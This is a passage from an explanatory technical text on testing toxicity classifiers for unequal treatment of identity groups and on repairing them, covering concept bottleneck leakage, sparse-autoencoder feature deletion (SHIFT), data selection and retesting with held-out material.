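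Later results have been mixed. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features using tags from Stack Exchange posts. With these labels, steering by features came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, though prompting still did better. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so part of the gain came from simpler concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activity were fixed at random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a feature.

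For a concept the tester can name, such as negative sentiment, a difference of means is simpler than features and works at least as well. Features, like other automatically discovered concepts, are more useful for suggesting what else to test.

### Decisions that pass through named concepts

Developers can also build a classifier that has to decide by way of concepts. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, put a layer between the language model and the answer in which each number stands for one named concept. A final linear layer, with few nonzero weights, turns these numbers into logits:

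logit = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

where *a*₁ is how strongly the text shows the first concept and *w*₁ is that concept's weight. As with the film-review classifier, anyone can look up how much a concept counts. On Yelp reviews, the model used 248 concepts and was 98.06% accurate, compared with 97.78% for an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa. When the researchers switched off the concept "overpriced", 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive.

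A concept with a fixed weight can still affect the output more for one group than for another, because its number can differ between sentences about different groups. Suppose negative sentiment has a weight of 0.8. If its number is 2 for "Immigrants are cruel" and 1 for "Disabled people are cruel", it adds 1.6 to the first sentence's logit and 0.8 to the second's. The tester still has to compare the concept's numbers across groups.

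The concept may also not match its name. A separate language model judged that only 79% of the 2,726 reviews clearly complained about prices. The training method may be one reason. Each concept belongs to a class, and Sun and colleagues set its training value to zero for every text from another class. "Overpriced" therefore gets a zero in every favourable review, even one that complains about prices. Setting these values to zero raised the accuracy on Yelp from 93.12% to 98.06%, but it also gives the concept layer information about the correct class. In a toxicity classifier trained this way, "negative sentiment" would get a zero for "Muslims are grieving", because the comment is harmless. The concept's value would then partly measure toxicity, and a tester would be wrong to read its weight as the weight of sentiment.

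Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) says task leakage occurs when a concept's number contains more information about the label than the true concept does. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), an image classifier's number for the concept "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, because the team helps predict that the person is male. Leakage doesn't always reduce accuracy, so ordinary testing can miss it.

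A stricter test is to shuffle the concept labels before training, so that they contain no information about the images. A classifier that really decides through its concepts should then do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a bottleneck with present-or-absent concepts stayed at or near chance, while a label-free bottleneck with continuous values was almost as accurate as before. Sun and colleagues' classifier also uses continuous values, so it should be tested the same way.

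More information bypasses the concept bottleneck in models that write text, because no list of concepts covers everything a sentence needs. Sun and colleagues added a second layer without named concepts and trained it to keep a linear classifier from detecting the named concepts in it. With this training, setting a concept by hand produced the intended kind of text 76% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset. Without it, the range was 21% to 69%, because the model could get the same information from the second layer.

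Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, has a similar gap. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* says that the model's representations are split into about 33,000 concepts named by people, about 100,000 learned in training, and a residual for the rest. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that when the residual was removed from a model with such a split, its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36, so the developers kept the residual. If the output layer is linear, a tester can divide *m* into the contributions of the three parts. If the residual contributes much more for comments about Muslims than for comments about women, the named concepts don't fully explain the difference in treatment.

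### When the model is closed

Many of the most capable models are available only through a web service, so testers can't use sparse autoencoders or CAVs on them. They can still use the rewriting tests, the written specification, the challenge sets, the error rates for each group, and Matton and colleagues' comparison of stated and actual reasons, which was designed for cases where only a model's answers are available.

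Some services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. If both answers are among them, the tester can calculate *m* directly. Otherwise the tester has to ask repeatedly and count the answers. At a true probability of 0.5, 50 answers give the logit a standard error of about 0.28, so the difference between two versions of a comment has a standard error of about 0.4. This is too imprecise to check the specification's limit of 0.2 on the effect of a group's name. Averaging over 100 pairs reduces the error to 0.04 but takes 10,000 requests per comparison. Borderline comments are again the best choice. If the true probability of a "yes" is 2%, all 50 answers will be "no" about 36% of the time, and then the logit can't be calculated.

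The service may also replace the model or add hidden instructions, and either can change the result as much as a new prompt can. The tester should therefore record the model's exact version and the date, and keep the test sentences to repeat the same test later.

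## Changing the classifier and testing it again

If the toxicity model breaks the specification, its developers can train it on more comments or edit it directly. The right repair depends on which rule it broke. The developers can try to remove the effect of a group's name completely, but they have to keep the effect of negative sentiment and make it equal for every group, which is harder.

### Filling gaps in the training data

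Nejadgholi and colleagues proposed a repair for the faults they found in 2022, but did not try it. Developers would collect and label positive and very positive comments about gay people, Black people and Muslims, because mentioning these groups raised the toxicity logit even in praise. They would also add very negative comments about disabled people, because the model responded too weakly to such comments.

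The proposal seems to need both harmless and abusive new comments about each group, and some of the harmless ones should be unhappy, like "Muslims are grieving". If all the new comments about disabled people are abusive, the model will most easily learn that the words "disabled people" are a sign of toxicity, which is the mistake it already makes with "gay people". Adding only praise of Muslims could likewise lower the logit of every comment about Muslims, including the abusive ones.

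### Choosing which texts to label

Labelling costs money, so it matters which texts people label. In their COVID study, Nejadgholi and colleagues tested a way of choosing them. Their Wikipedia classifier already recognised explicit anti-Asian abuse, so adding more examples of it would have helped little. To find implicit abuse, they devised a score called the Degree of Explicitness.

The score starts from a concept the classifier responds to strongly, explicit anti-Asian abuse, and measures how much one new text weakens the response. The researchers compute a CAV from *N* − 1 explicit examples and the new text:

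*v* = (1/*N*) (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ₋₁ + *r*ₙₑ𝓌)

They set *N* to 3, so each CAV averages two explicit examples and the new text. They repeat this with other explicit examples and average the TCAV scores. If the new text is explicitly abusive, the average stays close to 1. If it is implicitly abusive or harmless, it pulls the CAV away from explicit abuse and the average falls.

The researchers scored all 16,000 training tweets in the East-Asian Prejudice dataset, added the lowest-scoring ones to the Wikipedia training data, and retrained the classifier. They tried six amounts, from 1,000 to 6,000 tweets. For comparison, they also selected tweets by the usual method, which picks those the classifier is least confident about. The table gives the best result for each method. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are abusive with the share of abusive texts that the classifier flags, and a perfect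 score is 1.

| Tweets added | F1, East-Asian Prejudice | AUC, East-Asian Prejudice | F1, COVID-HATE | F1, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 3,000 with the lowest explicitness | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 4,000 with the lowest confidence | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| All 16,000 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The 3,000 chosen tweets worked better than all 16,000, and the classifier did as well as before on its old task. However, the researchers chose the best number of tweets for each method using the East-Asian Prejudice test set, so the results in that column look better than they should. The improvement was much smaller on COVID-HATE, which they didn't use for this choice. With 5,000 tweets, the two selection methods did about equally well.

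Ranking texts by the classifier's toxicity probability might have worked too, and it is simpler because it requires no concept examples. With a nearly linear head, a plain-average CAV mostly tests whether the classifier already rates its texts as toxic, so the Degree of Explicitness would rank texts by roughly how toxic the classifier rates them. The lowest scores would go to texts it confidently rates as harmless, which is where missed abuse is. Selecting by low confidence passes over these texts because it picks those with probabilities near 0.5. Nejadgholi and colleagues did not compare their score with the toxicity probability.

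The experiment shows that a few thousand well-chosen texts can teach a classifier to find abuse it used to miss. This supports the part of the 2022 proposal about disabled people. The study did not compare groups, so it provides little evidence about groups whose harmless comments the model flags too often.

### Toxic texts without the listed words

Garg and colleagues added the opposite kind of training example. They suspected that their classifier relied too heavily on a list of insulting words, so they had a language model write 1,000 toxic sentences that contained none of them, such as "I've seen better work from a kindergartener." They trained one classifier on 4,000 comments, half of them toxic, and another on the same comments plus the new sentences. They tested both on 200 texts from another source.

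The retrained classifier did worse, with F1 falling from 0.910 to 0.880. It flagged 15 harmless texts, up from 9, and missed 9 toxic texts both times. Total errors therefore rose from 18 to 24 in the paper's own figures, although the paper says that the new sentences reduced them. Six more errors among 104 harmless texts could be chance, but F1 also fell slightly in cross-validation, from 0.856 to 0.844.

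Garg and colleagues conclude that over-attribution persisted. They infer this from the errors and do not report new concept scores for the retrained classifier. Still, one would expect this result, because adding toxic sentences without the word "idiot" does not change how often comments with "idiot" are toxic. Nothing in the added sentences should make the classifier rely on the word less. The additions also raised the toxic share of the training data from 50% to 60%, which by itself could make a classifier flag more comments as toxic.

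Training the classifier on harmless sentences that contain the words would address the problem directly. Garg and colleagues reject this option because they consider the words inherently toxic. But their own test set includes a harmless example, "Damn it feels great to see a good Bulls team", and people who object to abuse often repeat the abusive words.

### Deleting what should not count

Developers can also edit the model, for example by deleting a concept's direction from the representation, as in the deletion tests, and retraining the head on what is left. Holstege and colleagues proved that if the head is linear and is retrained without a penalty on large weights, all methods that delete the same directions lead to the same predictions. In that case, the choice between LEACE and SPLICE makes no difference. The choice matters if developers penalize large weights or keep the old head.

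Deletion requires someone to name the concept and collect examples of it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced a method called SHIFT that starts from the model's own features instead. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by recognising gender alone. The repair has four steps:

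1. Use sparse autoencoders to split the model's internal vectors into features, and estimate from gradients how much the classifier's performance would change if each feature were zero. Keep the features with large effects. There were 67.
2. Have a person look at the texts in which each feature is most active and the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the occupation. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, for instance because they promoted language associated with women.
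3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the original data.

The researchers then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table's middle column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% would mean no connection. The last column shows the classifier's accuracy on the group where it did worst, out of the four.

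| Classifier | Correct occupation | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT performed nearly as well as the classifier trained on balanced data, without using any labels that separate gender from occupation. Choosing features by human judgment also compared well with choosing them automatically. When Marks and colleagues used such labels to pick the 55 features that contributed most to recognising gender, accuracy for occupation was the same as with SHIFT, but accuracy for the worst group was only 62.9%.

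Researchers have since turned the task into a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, which *Aligned Training* (2026) uses. *AbsTopK* (2025) gives the score as the share of the possible improvement that deletion achieves:

score = (accuracy after deletion − original accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − original accuracy)

For SHIFT without further training, this is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

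The method needs sparse autoencoders for the model. It cannot act on what they fail to capture, which here was 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's internal vectors. The task was also unusually clear-cut, since gender should play no part in recognising a nurse.

### When the concept should still count

Sentiment is different because the specification requires negative sentiment to raise the toxicity logit. Suppose the contrast between negative and neutral sentences is 1.0 for women and 0.4 for disabled people. Deleting sentiment would bring both contrasts close to 0, so the classifier would satisfy equal weight but fail that requirement. SHIFT would leave the unequal effect in place, because a person would rightly judge a feature for negative wording relevant and keep it.

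Deletion is better suited to removing the effect of a group's name on a neutral sentence. But predicting the identity attack label requires information about whether a comment names a group, so the developers would have to give that label a separate head and leave the information in that head's input.

For a relevant concept, changing the proportions in the training data is more promising. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for patterns that should not influence the classifier. A language model proposes patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text has it. The method keeps the patterns that correlate with a label and tests whether editing them out of a text changes the classifier's output. It then retrains only the last layer, on data in which every combination of pattern and label is equally common. On Civil Comments, accuracy for the worst combination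 of identity group and label was 70.1%, the same as with human-annotated groups.

The check with edited texts was useful. In a sentiment classification task, it showed that the classifier used none of the patterns tested, and retraining on those patterns did not help.

If all combinations are equally common, the pattern no longer helps the classifier, so for sentiment the result would be much the same as deletion. Developers could instead use the same proportions for every group. For example, 40% of negative comments and 5% of neutral ones could be toxic, whether they are about women or disabled people. Sentiment would then still be informative, and equally so for both groups.

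Another option is to train against the sensitivity itself. *Concept Distillation* (2023) adds a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

*L* = *L*₀ + λ |cos θ|

Here *L*₀ is the ordinary loss, θ is the angle between its gradient and the CAV, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Replacing |cos θ| with 1 − |cos θ| makes the model more sensitive to the concept instead. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) also penalises sensitivity along a CAV. To correct unequal use of the concept, developers could penalise the difference between two groups' contrasts.

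Training can improve the score without changing the classifier's behaviour. Suppose a representation has two numbers, and the logit equals the first, which stores sentiment. The CAV is (1, 0) and the slope of the logit along it is 1. Training could move sentiment to the second number and change the head to use it. The slope along the old CAV would then be 0, but every comment would get the same logit as before. Recomputing the CAV would reveal this, because the new CAV would be (0, 1) and the slope along it would again be 1.

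### A repair that changed only the explanations

El Kacemi and colleagues fine-tuned LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case involves. During training, they added a penalty that pushed apart the representations of 38 pairs of opposites related to warmth and competence, two dimensions along which people tend to stereotype groups. They trained each version five times with different random seeds. The penalty made explanations worse but did not change the gaps between groups.

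The average gap in positive predictions went from 0.119 to 0.117 for ethnicity and from 0.149 to 0.156 for gender. When the researchers kept only the 5% of tokens that SHAP ranked highest and masked the rest, the predicted probability changed by an average of 0.128 before the repair and 0.170 afterwards. The highest-ranked words therefore accounted for less of the prediction after the repair. Masking most of a document produces unnatural input, which may have affected this measure, although a second explanation method gave similar results.

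As a control, the researchers matched each word with a random partner. The explanations got worse by about as much, and the gaps again stayed the same, so the meaning of the pairs didn't matter. Without this control, the researchers might have thought that removing stereotypes had made the explanations worse.

Repeating the training with different seeds also changed the conclusion about the penalty. With the first seed, the penalty seemed to improve F1 by about 0.013, but average F1 over all five seeds fell by 0.014.

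The experiment is a reason to repeat the checks on the CAVs after a repair, such as testing whether the CAVs rank real negative comments above positive ones. It does not show that a repair makes CAVs less reliable, because it did not use them.

### Why the retest needs new material

A model can also overfit to the tests used to check it. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) fine-tuned BERT on parts of *HateCheck* and tested it on the rest. In separate runs, they held back one identity group, one of the 29 tests, or one of the 11 classes of tests, such as negation or counter-speech.

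The models did far better on the kinds of sentence they had trained on. They also improved on groups and individual tests they had not seen, but not on unseen classes of test. Their F1 fell significantly on two ordinary collections of labelled tweets. For example, one harmless tweet asked for a scholarship, with spaces typed between the letters. The model gave it a 98% probability of being harmless before the fine-tuning and 1% afterwards. *HateCheck* uses such spacing only in hateful sentences, so the model had probably learned to treat the spacing as hateful.

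The models adapted to new groups more easily than to new kinds of sentence. Luz de Araujo and Roth suggest that this is because *HateCheck* puts different group names into the same templates. A retest of the toxicity model that only replaces "Muslims" with "Sikhs" would therefore be too easy, and it needs new sentence patterns as well. A sound retest could go as follows:

1. Before the repair, set aside half of the adjectives at each level of sentiment, one family of templates, several alternative group names and at least two whole groups. Keep all of them out of the new training data.
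2. Train the repaired classifier with five different seeds. Train a control the same way, with an equal number of randomly chosen comments in place of the selected ones.
3. Compute new CAVs from each classifier's own representations, and check them on real comments.
4. Measure the group contrasts and the effects of the names with the reserved material, then repeat the tests with rewritten comments and the challenge set. The rewritten comments are especially important if the training penalised a sensitivity.
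5. Report the true and false positive rates for each group on labelled comments, and the accuracy on the original test set.
6. Apply the original specification, and use a limit on lost accuracy that the developers set before the repair.

The fifth step checks that a repair hasn't evened out the contrasts by making the classifier worse for everyone. If the contrast for disabled people rises from 0.4 to 0.9 but the classifier also flags twice as many harmless comments about them, the repair has introduced a new fault, and the developers need to add more harmless comments about disabled people to the training data. If they use the reserved sentences to guide the next repair, they also need a new reserved set.
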